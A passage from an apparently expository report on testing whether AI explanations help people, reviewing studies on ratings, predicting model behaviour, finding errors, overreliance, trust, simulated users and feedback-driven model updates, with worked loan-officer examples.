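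Participants flagged an average of 2.4 cases with ExCritique and 1.7 with the spreadsheet, after opening about six cases with each. The difference is barely statistically significant. Participants also felt they understood the explanations and the scores better with ExCritique, although they didn't find it easier to use or trust the scores significantly more. The researchers counted every case that a participant considered a problem without checking whether it was one, so the extra cases may include false alarms.

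One interviewed professor's team has people rate a small part of the data and compares those ratings with the automated scores for the rest. Developers who do this can find out how often a low score marks a bad explanation before they use the scores to filter training data or approve a release.

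## Testing whether explanations help people

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still not help a loan officer who reads it. She may misunderstand it, skip it, or assume a loan refusal was right because the explanation is well written. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to test them on people. They can measure people's opinions, which are easy to collect, or their decisions, which are harder to measure.

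| Test | Example question for the officer | What a good result establishes | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rating | How helpful was this explanation? | People like it | A few survey questions | Whether they learned anything |
| Predicting the model | What would the model decide if the baker earned £35,000? | People know how the model behaves | New inputs, the model's answers to them, and predictions made without the explanation | Whether people notice when the model is wrong |
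| Finding errors | Is this refusal a mistake, and what caused it? | People can check the model's work | Cases with known mistakes | Whether people would check without being asked |
| Deciding with the model's help | Should the bank lend to her? | Decisions improve | Realistic cases, suitable participants and several comparison groups | Why the decisions improved |

An explanation that does well on one test may not do well on another. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) warn in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that how well people guess a model's prediction can be a misleading guide to how well they will make decisions with its help.

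### Why ratings are not enough

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested whether people rate a useful explanation above an empty one. Its 189 participants chose the ages at which imaginary Americans should claim Social Security, the US state pension. Claiming later brings larger monthly payments but fewer of them, so the best age depends on how long the person will live and, for couples, on what each partner is entitled to.

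Participants practised on ten cases, and after each one they saw the best ages for claiming. A third of them saw nothing else. Another third also got an empty explanation, for instance that claiming at 70 pays this person the most in the long run. The rest got an actionable explanation, for instance that this person will live a long time and should therefore claim later to get larger payments. Everyone then did ten new cases without explanations.

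| Explanations during practice | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Empty | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

In the test, people who had read actionable explanations were about half a year closer to the best age than people who had read empty ones (p = 0.0025). Yet the two groups were equally satisfied with the program that explained the cases, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. A developer who compared only satisfaction would have had no reason to choose the actionable explanations.

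The evidence that actionable explanations are better than none is weaker. The difference in test error could be due to chance (p = 0.073), although the group given actionable explanations did earn larger bonuses for accuracy (p = 0.036). The finding of equal satisfaction was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). The researchers wrote both kinds of explanation themselves, so the experiment tests how people respond to explanations, not how well an AI system produces them.

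The wording of the survey matters too. When the researchers asked how much the explanations had helped people understand the cases, they could not establish whether the two groups' scores differed or were equal. People who had made smaller errors gave higher scores on this question. They had just seen their test results, so they may have been rating their own success as much as the explanations. A survey can still reveal that an explanation annoys or confuses people, but researchers also need an objective test.

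### Predicting the model's answers

A direct way to test whether people understand a model is to have them predict what it will do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer to it, then asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question. The volunteers made their predictions first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

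With the explanations, people's accuracy rose only slightly, from 61.4% to 63.4%, but they became much more confident, with average confidence rising from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The accuracy gain was 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The Normalized Simulatability Gain, which measures the gain as a share of the possible improvement, was about 5%. Some of the extra confidence may have come from practice, since the phase with explanations always came second.

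Participants' notes suggest that an explanation helps when it states a condition that applies directly to the follow-up question. For example, one explanation mentioned school lunch programmes for eligible pupils, and a participant could apply that condition to a follow-up about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. Explanations helped less when the follow-up changed a condition they had not covered. Some led people away from a correct prediction. In Hong and Roth's example, a participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

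The result also depends on the follow-up questions. Accuracy rose by six points when the researchers made the follow-up by adding background facts to the original question, but fell by two when GPT-3.5 wrote it. These differences are uncertain because each type had only 100 predictions, but a researcher could make an explanation look better or worse by choosing different questions.

Someone who predicts the model's outputs well may still not know when they are wrong. To test whether the officer recognises a mistake, evaluators need cases with known correct answers.

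### Finding the mistake

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 students check solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats, decided whether each solution was correct, and picked out the faulty step if it was not. The formats were plain text, highlighted text that appeared one step at a time, lines resembling a computer program, and a graph with arrows from each quantity to the ones calculated from it.

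| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The paper calls the first column an error detection rate, but the column also includes verdicts on correct solutions. More importantly, nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so someone who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, more than any group averaged. The second column is better evidence, because the solutions had four to seven steps and someone guessing which step was wrong would usually miss. On that measure, the graph's advantage over plain text is 19 points.

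All three interactive formats beat plain text on both measures but did not differ significantly from one another. They shared several features, including a summary of the problem and a consistent colour for each quantity, so the drawing itself may not have caused the improvement. The differences in time could be due to chance. The paper also reports the same overall test statistic for verdicts, faulty steps and times, which is probably a copying mistake.

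Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms. A format that made students suspicious of every solution would have done well. The students also knew they were supposed to look for errors, whereas someone using a chatbot for homework may not be thinking about errors at all.

### Measuring reliance

In ordinary use, people decide case by case whether to accept the system's output. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, separate two ways of getting this wrong. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Reliance is appropriate when a person does neither. As rates, they are:

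overreliance = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

underreliance = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

For yes-or-no decisions, the two rates determine how often the person ends up with the right answer:

accuracy = share of outputs that are right × (1 − underreliance) + share that are wrong × (1 − overreliance)

Suppose a bank's model is right about 80 of 100 applications, and the officer accepts 76 of the right decisions and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Her underreliance is 5% (4 of 80), her overreliance is 60% (12 of 20), and her accuracy is 84% (76 right decisions accepted plus 8 wrong ones rejected). She is more accurate than the model, which scores 80%, but her accuracy alone would not show that she accepted most of its mistakes.

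A person who accepts a wrong output might have made the same mistake alone, so acceptance doesn't always show reliance on the system. Some studies therefore ask for the person's own answer first, then show the AI's suggestion and ask for a final answer. Researchers can then count how often people change their answers, and whether they change from wrong to right or from right to wrong. But answering first may itself affect how people treat the suggestion.

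### Five ways to present an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured reliance on AI answers among people who mostly couldn't check them. They gave high school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers each person saw were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

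Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. The other four each saw the answer and either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation arguing only that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against the answer.

The paper reports each group's accuracy and the share of right answers it accepted. Because half the answers were wrong, the formula above gives the share of wrong answers accepted:

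wrong answers accepted = 1 + right answers accepted − 2 × accuracy

For the group that saw only the answer, this is 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538, or about 53%.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 54% | 47% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% | 44% |
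| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 58% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% | 41% |

The paper also directly reports the share of wrong answers accepted, with slightly different figures of 54.2% for the answer alone and 54.0% for the trace. Even the order of those two groups therefore depends on which table one uses.

The last column shows the paper's main measure, "false trust", which is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The group that saw no explanation did worst on this measure, although the paper's introduction says that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust over this baseline. The measure also depends on how many right answers people accept. Given 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people who saw only the answer would accept about 114, of which 53 would be wrong. People with the one-sided explanation would accept about 133,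 of which 58 would be wrong. They would accept more wrong answers but have lower false trust, because they would also accept more right answers. For a developer who worries about people accepting errors, the overreliance rate is easier to interpret.

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support "only", since the group that saw the trace was equally accurate. The trace group accepted more answers, both right and wrong. Which is preferable depends on how often the model errs. If the model were right 90% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates, those reading the trace would judge 73% of answers correctly and those reading both sides 66%. The arguments against the answer would lead people to reject about nine more right answers for each extra error they caught. That may be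 worthwhile in a hospital but tiresome in a homework app. In practice, the rates would probably shift as people learned how reliable the model was.

The sample is too small to settle any of this. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 53% and 47% is only six or seven judgements. With groups of this size, the margin of error on a difference is about 14 points, and the largest gap in the column is under 12. The true margin is wider because each person made four of the judgements. Detecting a six-point difference reliably would take about 250 people per group. The 15-point rise in right answers accepted with a trace is just outside the margin, but five groups allow ten comparisons, and one of them could show a difference this large by chance. The main text reports no significance tests. The study is best treated as a well-designed pilot of a plausible idea that needs testing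 at scale.

The study also adds to the evidence against using ratings to evaluate explanations. After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The one-sided explanation was rated highest, with 83% saying yes, even though a different model had written it after the answer was produced. The actual trace was rated lowest, at 57%. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. People rated the trace after judging the answer, so their judgement may have influenced the rating, but a high rating clearly did not indicate that the trace had helped them judge well.

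### When explanations reduce overreliance

An explanation can improve people's accuracy just by persuading them to defer to an AI that is more accurate than they are. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in many earlier studies where explanations seemed to improve decisions, the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone scored 87%.

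Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that blindly agreeing with it would not make people more accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge the sentiment of beer and book reviews or answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. In all three tasks, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant benefit over showing the AI's confidence. People who saw explanations were often more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

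Bansal and colleagues also tried showing evidence for the AI's second choice. In a pilot with 50 people per group, this made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but they did better overall when they saw evidence only for the first choice. In the main study, an adaptive version that showed evidence for both choices only when the AI was unsure did not significantly improve accuracy either. These results are a reason to be cautious about showing people arguments for and against, as Palod and colleagues did in a much smaller study.

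Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that such results arise because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. A person can do the task alone, use the explanation to check the AI, or accept the AI's answer with no effort. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. In many studies, checking is not much easier. Reading an argument about a passage takes about as long as reading the passage, and judging an AI's calorie estimate for each ingredient is about as hard as estimating the whole meal.

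Five experiments with 731 people tested whether explanations reduce overreliance, meaning acceptance of an AI's wrong answers. Participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Mazes suit this test because tracing a proposed route is much quicker than finding one. On easy mazes, people who saw explanations accepted as many wrong answers as people who saw only the AI's prediction. As the mazes became harder, explanations began to reduce overreliance, especially when they were easy to follow. Overreliance also fell when a correct answer earned more money. In the final experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes.

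The theory fits the other studies fairly well. Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants couldn't solve, so checking the trace was hard too. Zhou and colleagues tested graphs that made the same solution easier to follow, and people found more of the faulty steps.

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested AI explanations with two groups of professionals doing realistic work. Factory workers at Siemens inspected photos of electronic products for defects, and radiologists in the United States looked for lesions in chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from the AI, and half of each group also saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the score.

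| Result | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a person's accuracy on healthy or faultless cases and their accuracy on diseased or faulty ones. It improved in both groups, and neither group spent longer on the images. Overreliance fell from about 14% to 3% among the factory workers but rose from 42% to 49% among the radiologists, whose accuracy improved only because they overruled fewer correct predictions.

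The difference may come from how much effort it takes to check a highlighted area. The factory workers had a photo of a faultless product for comparison, so once the heatmap pointed to a component, they could quickly see whether anything was wrong with it. A radiologist who looks at a highlighted patch of lung still has to decide whether it is a lesion, which is the hard part of the job. The experiment didn't test this possibility, and the two settings differed in many other ways.

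Links to evidence can make a language model's answers easier to check. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a think-aloud study followed by an experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation also reduced overreliance when people noticed them. Readers can spot a contradiction without expertise, but developers can't assume that the explanation for a wrong answer will contain one.

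Designers can also force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which these measures reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct predictions. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

Explanations can't help people who don't read them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then gave a final answer. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on that last stage. The researchers also hid an instruction to choose the wrong option in one explanation, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation missed the instruction.

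In every one of those hidden tests, the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, so participants had little reason to read further and were not necessarily being careless. Across the study, people spent about 46% less time on the final decision when the AI agreed with them. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the suggestions, close to the 73% accuracy the researchers had set for the AI. But quick agreement is risky when the person and the AI make the same mistake. It is also a problem for a system that relies on users to correct its reasons, because an officer who skips the explanation whenever she agrees with a decision won't notice when the model reached the right decision for the wrong reason.

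A study that compares groups with and without explanations measures the effect of displaying them, whether or not people read them. If it finds no effect, the explanations may have been unhelpful or people may not have read them. Recording reading times, as Spillner and colleagues did, helps tell these cases apart.

### Why more trust is not the goal

Developers often justify explanations by saying that they build trust. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. This is a weak relationship (1 would be perfect) and corresponds to about 4% of the variation in trust. Results also varied widely between studies, by more than chance would produce, so 0.20 isn't a good forecast for any particular system. There is some doubt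 about which studies the average covers, because Atf and Lewis say they excluded qualitative studies but count 30 that measured trust through interviews and observation. Most of the systems were not generative AI.

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that explanations help. Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, and it may not match how trustworthy the system is. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow, a heatmap that highlights the snow should make people trust the classifier less. A lender could use the polite letter about the baker's income to make its staff trust a faulty model. Atf and Lewis recommend that designers try to make the system trustworthy instead of trying to raise trust directly. They also distinguish between showing people selected information to win their trust and giving them everything relevant so that they can decide for themselves. The one-sided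 explanations in Palod and colleagues' study are an example of the first.

Too much trust is especially harmful in a system that learns from corrections. An officer who believes every refusal corrects none of them, so the errors stay in the model and don't appear in the feedback records. Researchers can make a trust questionnaire more informative by asking about individual outputs and comparing the scores for right and wrong ones. An explanation should raise trust in right outputs relative to wrong ones. If it raises both scores equally, it has made the system more persuasive without helping people tell the two apart.

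### Whether simulated users can replace people

Studies with hundreds of participants are slow and expensive, and each new version of a model or display may need another one. Developers could ask a language model to play the user instead. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, checked this idea against an earlier experiment called Rel-A.I. In that experiment, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose between using the answer and looking it up themselves. The questions covered five subjects, and the wording expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty, which gives 15 rates to compare. These are four of them, for people and two of the simulated users:

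| Subject and wording | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics, strong certainty | 90.1% | 43.2% | 55.2% |
| College mathematics, weak certainty | 14.6% | 13.5% | 0.9% |
| Law, strong certainty | 83.3% | 33.4% | 1.8% |
| Law, weak certainty | 7.3% | 7.3% | 0.0% |

Mistral Small came closest of the four models, but its rates were off by 22.5 percentage points on average, compared with 27.2 for guessing the people's overall average every time. Like people, the models relied more on confident wording, so they ranked the 15 conditions in roughly the right order. They did much worse at predicting the differences between subjects. Mistral Small's average error on these was 8.3 points, while assuming that the subject made no difference would have given an error of 4.6. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the experiment with 50 new people would give an error of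 about 3.5.

Telling the models to play different kinds of people didn't solve the problem. Phi 3.5 mini, a smaller model, came closer to the human rates, its average error falling from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but its error on the differences between subjects rose from 10.3 to 17.2.

Wang and Hu used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and the strongest current models might do better. Their comparison also rests on a single study whose individual responses are not public. It concerns the wording of an answer rather than an explanation.

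Hong and Roth's experiment offers more direct evidence about explanations because they gave the prediction task to both language models and people. Explanations improved accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker model and about 15 for a stronger one, compared with two points for people. Part of this gap may come from the task, since the models could apparently decline to predict while people always had to guess, and people saw only a sample of the material. But even on questions both had answered, a model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. A developer who relied on the models to stand in for people would have concluded that the explanations were very useful.

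Simulated users can still save time before a study, for example by revealing that a follow-up question has no clear answer or that a button doesn't work. But so far, simulations have not reliably shown whether an explanation makes real people accept more errors.

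## Testing the full cycle of explanation, feedback and update

A system can have faithful explanations and a sound update method and still get worse as people use it. Suppose a bank's model has refused 500 loan applications, 100 of them because of the applicant's postcode. The explanations name the postcode in 90 of those 100 cases. A loan officer, working quickly, notices it in 54 of those, marks it as irrelevant in 43 and marks the wrong factor in the other 11. She also marks a valid factor, such as a low income, as irrelevant in 40 of the 400 justified refusals. The update method applies all 94 corrections as entered, including the 51 that are wrong.

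These explanations would score high on a faithfulness test, and the update method would do well in an experiment with perfect corrections. Neither test covers the officer's reading and marking, where the problem arises. Teso and colleagues warn that uninformed feedback wastes effort and can make a model worse. Developers therefore need to test the whole cycle, with people making the corrections.

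### What to measure

| Measure | In the bank's case | What the bank could miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the corrections | 43 of 94 corrections are valid (46%), and they cover 43 of the 100 faults | The model may be learning from the officer's mistakes |
| Improvement without the confound | Accuracy on applications where postcode doesn't predict repayment | The model may still rely on postcode |
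| Damage elsewhere | Share of previously right decisions that are now wrong | A small overall gain may hide many new errors |
| Effort per improvement | Minutes of the officer's time per percentage point gained | Ordinary labelling may be cheaper |
| Users' beliefs | The officer's estimates of accuracy before and after the update, compared with the true figures | She may stop checking too early, or stop giving feedback |

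The effect of an invalid or missing correction depends on the update method. One invalid edit to a rule can do a lot of harm, but a training penalty may still work if the user misses half the faults.

The damage an update does needs its own measure because accuracy combines gains and losses. If a model is right on 800 of 1,000 applications and an update fixes 60 errors but spoils 50 right answers, accuracy rises from 80% to 81%. The bank would see a slight improvement, but 50 applicants whom the old model would have judged correctly would get wrong decisions.

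### A comparison with four groups

To find out which part of the cycle causes a result, researchers can randomly assign people to four versions of the system: one with neither explanations nor feedback, one with explanations only, one with feedback only, and one with both. EluciDebug's test compared only two versions, so it could not show which part caused its results.

| Contrast | What it shows |
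|---|---|
| Explanations only − neither | The effect of seeing reasons without being able to respond |
| Feedback only − neither | The effect of responding without seeing reasons |
| Both − feedback only | What explanations add for people who can respond |
| Both − explanations only | What feedback adds for people who see reasons |
| (Both − feedback only) − (explanations only − neither) | Whether explanations have a different effect when people can respond |

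Researchers call the last of these the interaction. It is the hardest to measure because it combines the random error of all four groups. Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

The comparison that matters for the model's accuracy is between the "both" and "feedback only" groups, because the other two give the model no feedback to learn from. All four groups are useful for studying people's decisions and beliefs. Participants in every group should judge every case, even if some of their judgements go only to the researchers. Otherwise, the people who give feedback may differ from the rest just because they paid more attention.

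### Explanations and feedback, together and apart

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, ran an extended version of this comparison twice, with 180 people each time. Participants evaluated a model for sorting their boss's email into hockey and baseball, the same topics as in EluciDebug's test. Each person reviewed 20 messages with the model's predictions. Half the participants also saw the three most influential words highlighted. A third of the participants could give no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the labels, and a third named three words per message that the model should use. All three groups also told the researchers the right topic.

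One experiment used a weak model that scored 76.5% on test messages, and the other used a strong model that scored 94.4%. Each group had about 30 people. The table shows how many of them agreed, at least slightly, that they would find the model frustrating or would trust it. "Feedback" here means naming words.

| Group | Frustrated by the weak model | Trusted the weak model | Trusted the strong model |
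|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 57% | 90% |
| Feedback only | 23% | 77% | 63% |
| Explanations only | 73% | 30% | 73% |
| Both | 48% | 45% | 83% |

With the weak model, explanations lowered trust by 27 points among people who couldn't respond and by 32 among those who named words. The interaction of −5 points is well within the margin of error of more than 30. Explanations increased frustration and feedback reduced it, so the group that received explanations but couldn't give feedback was the most frustrated. That group's written comments suggest that they were frustrated mainly by the model's poor quality, which the highlighted words exposed, rather than by having no way to fix it.

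With the strong model, explanations lowered trust by 17 points among people who couldn't respond but raised it by 20 points among those who named words. The 37-point difference between these effects is statistically significant. Of the individual comparisons, only the drop from 90% to 63% remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. People may dislike being asked for detailed help when they can't see why the model needs it.

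Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend offering explanations and feedback together, although the combination did not produce the highest trust with either model. More trust isn't the goal in itself, so a more useful measure is whether people trusted the strong model more than the weak one. Among people with both features, trust was 38 points higher for the strong model. Among those who named words without seeing explanations, it was 14 points higher for the weak model. This suggests that explanations helped people judge the model's quality, though the comparison is between two separate experiments and so is weaker evidence than a contrast within one of them.

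In *Explainable Active Learning*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2021) studied people teaching a model that chose which examples they would label. They compared ordinary labelling, labelling after seeing the model's prediction, and labelling after seeing both the prediction and an explanation, which separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Explanations helped people calibrate their trust and encouraged richer feedback, but they also increased mental effort and anchored people to the model's judgement. These effects depended on people's knowledge of the task, their experience with AI and how much they enjoyed demanding thought.

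Anchoring is a particular problem for corrections, which are useful only where they differ from what the model already does. There is a hint of anchoring in Smith-Renner and colleagues' results. People who saw the weak model's highlighted words chose the same words 28% of the time, compared with 21% for people who had not seen them. With the strong model, the figures were 52% and 40%.

After the sessions, the researchers applied each person's feedback to a copy of the model. Naming words raised the weak model's accuracy from 76.5% to 86.2% on average, and labels raised it to 83.6%. Seeing explanations changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points. This suggests that EluciDebug's advantage may have come more from word editing than from the explanations. However, Smith-Renner and colleagues' participants gave feedback on only one batch and never saw an updated model, so they could not learn from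 its explanations over several rounds.

The result also shows why counting actions is a poor measure of effort. Each person named about 60 words for an accuracy gain of 9.7 points, or supplied 20 labels for a gain of 7.1. Labels raised accuracy more per item, but naming a word may take more or less time than choosing a label, and the paper doesn't report times for each group. With the strong model, the same effort on either kind of feedback raised accuracy by no more than 1.4 points.

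Many participants misunderstood how the model would change. Of the 60 people who could give the weak model no feedback, 47% expected it to improve anyway. When the researchers showed them a message the model had got wrong, 53% predicted that the model would now get it right. Only 13% explained that the model had nothing to learn from. An officer who expects the model to improve without feedback might leave an error uncorrected.

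### How correcting a system affects people's opinion of it

People who correct a system spend more time on its mistakes than people who only note them, and may end up with a worse opinion of it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, tested this with 153 people and a system that supposedly drew boxes around faces in photos. Participants reviewed three rounds of 30 photos. Some only judged whether each result was right. Others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and the researchers told them the system would learn from their corrections between rounds.

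In fact, the researchers had prepared all the boxes in advance. Accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%, whatever participants did. People who corrected boxes gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and trusted it less, even when it improved. But only the people who made corrections believed that the system was learning from them, so either the correcting or the belief could have caused the result.

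*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated the effect of correcting the system from the effect of believing that it was updating. In the first of three experiments, 107 people reviewed the same kind of photos, and the system's accuracy stayed at 80% throughout. Half of the groups corrected boxes and half only judged the results. Within each half, the researchers told one group that the system was updating and the other that their answers were for quality control. What people believed about updating had no significant effect on any measure. Correcting boxes did have an effect, but a different one from before.

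| People who corrected boxes, compared with those who only judged | 2020 study | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy | Lower | No significant difference (p = 0.050) |
| Trust | Lower | No significant difference |
| Perceived change over the rounds | No significant difference | Worse |

The abstract of the 2026 paper nevertheless reports that feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy whether or not the system improved. That describes the 2020 results, since the system in the new experiments never improved. The abstract also reports growing distrust over time, although participants answered the trust questions only once, at the end. Their estimate of accuracy did fall between the first and third rounds across all the groups.

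The new experiment isn't an independent replication either, because two of its four groups are people from the 2020 study. The researchers recruited only the other two groups afresh, so they did not randomly assign people across all four, which weakens the comparison. The effect on perceived change was small and only just statistically significant. Together, the two studies make it plausible that correcting obvious mistakes gives people a slightly worse impression of a system, but their results differ on which belief changes.

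The other two experiments in the 2026 paper used text. A classifier decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook and showed the five words that had contributed most to its decision. One group gave no feedback. Another corrected the classifier's answers and rated the words, and a third did the same but also replaced the words with a better list. The classifier was again right 80% of the time in each of three rounds, and the updates were again fictitious. The first of these experiments had 144 online workers. The second repeated it with 94 students and varied the order of the rounds, in case the original order had affected the results.

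Neither experiment found a significant effect of feedback on estimated accuracy, trust or the perceived relevance of the words. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that this is because the choice of the best five words is partly a matter of opinion. Users may feel that they are teaching the system their own judgement when they choose words, whereas moving a box feels like correcting its mistakes.

This explanation is reasonable but untested. The text experiments also differed from the photo experiment in subject, length and whether they included an explanation, since the box around a face in the photo experiment is largely part of the answer. Finding an effect in one experiment but not in another doesn't show that the two effects differ. A direct test would keep the task the same and vary only how much the corrections depend on opinion.

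In both text experiments, people thought the classifier became more accurate over the three rounds. Those who gave no feedback thought so too, so giving feedback can't be the reason. Participants may have become used to the classifier's way of choosing words. When nothing had changed, people saw a decline in the photo experiment and an improvement in the text experiments, so asking users whether an update worked may mislead developers. But people can detect large changes. In the 2020 study, participants' ratings of change matched the direction of the real 20-point rises and falls.

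### Whether the order of errors affects corrections

Users meet a system's errors in some order, and that order may influence how carefully they check. Active learning, for example, may bring up most of a model's mistakes early. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested this with 713 people in two experiments. Participants saw blurred photos, each with a box that supposedly showed which part had led a classifier to detect a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The researchers measured the accuracy of each correction as

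accuracy = part of the true face area inside the person's box / whole true face area

In the first experiment, 359 people checked 40 boxes, of which 60% were correct. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. The groups' average accuracy was 76%, 76% and 75%. The clearest effect of order was on difficult photos with misplaced boxes, where people who had seen more errors early agreed slightly less with the classifier.

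In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions with a supposed update in between. The first session contained 40%, 60% or 80% correct boxes, and the second was the same for everyone. Average accuracy in the second session was 78% in all three groups. Order had no significant effect on people's opinion of the classifier in either experiment. Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order isn't a serious problem for explanatory interactive learning, and their results support this for simple visual corrections.

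In the first experiment, participants also made correct boxes worse. They increased the average share of the face area covered by misplaced boxes from 12.5% to 69%, but reduced the share covered by correct boxes from 100% to 80%. Overall, the classifier's boxes covered about 65% of the face area and the participants' boxes about 76%. Coverage would have been about 88% if participants had left the correct boxes alone, so unnecessary changes cancelled about half of the benefit.

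Most of this damage occurred on the difficult photos, and people with clearer images and more time would probably do less damage. Even so, an experiment limited to the misplaced boxes would have missed it. A system could reduce the damage by asking users to confirm changes to explanations that the model is confident about, but this might also discourage them from correcting mistakes that the model is confident about.

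### What fictitious updates and simulated users leave out

Neither Honeycutt and colleagues nor Pesenti and colleagues used a system that learned, which is reasonable because a complete interactive system is hard to build. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2020) recommends "Wizard of Oz" studies for testing interactive explanations unless the main aim is to deploy the system. In these studies, people believe they are using a working system while the researchers control what it does. Everyone can also see the same outputs, so a change in opinion can't come from one person having trained a better model than another.

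A study can't show whether corrections help if the system's updates are fictitious. Fictitious updates also put people in the unusual position of making corrections that have no effect. In Honeycutt and colleagues' 2026 photo experiment, people who were told that the system was updating gave an average rating of only 4.7 out of 7 to the statement that it used their feedback correctly. Some probably noticed that nothing had changed.

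Papers that propose new update methods usually have the opposite weakness. They do update a model, but often with simulated users, as in the largest tests of CAIPI and Deep Interaction. The simulated users rarely make the mistakes real people do, such as overlooking a confound or spoiling a correct explanation. Pesenti and colleagues observe that most research on explanatory interactive learning concerns algorithms rather than human factors.

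| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Real people, fictitious update | How giving feedback affects people | Whether their corrections improve the model |
| Real people, update after the session | How much their corrections improve the model | Whether they would correct better after seeing the effects |
| Simulated user, real update | What the method achieves with a given set of corrections | Whether people can and will supply those corrections |
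| Real people, real updates | Whether the whole cycle works | Whether opinions change because people gave feedback or because the model improved |

Researchers can make simulations more realistic by measuring people's mistakes in a small study and building them into the simulated user. In the bank's case, the simulated user would miss 57% of the faults and wrongly correct 10% of the sound refusals. A method that works only with perfect corrections would then fail in the simulation, before the bank pays for a large trial.

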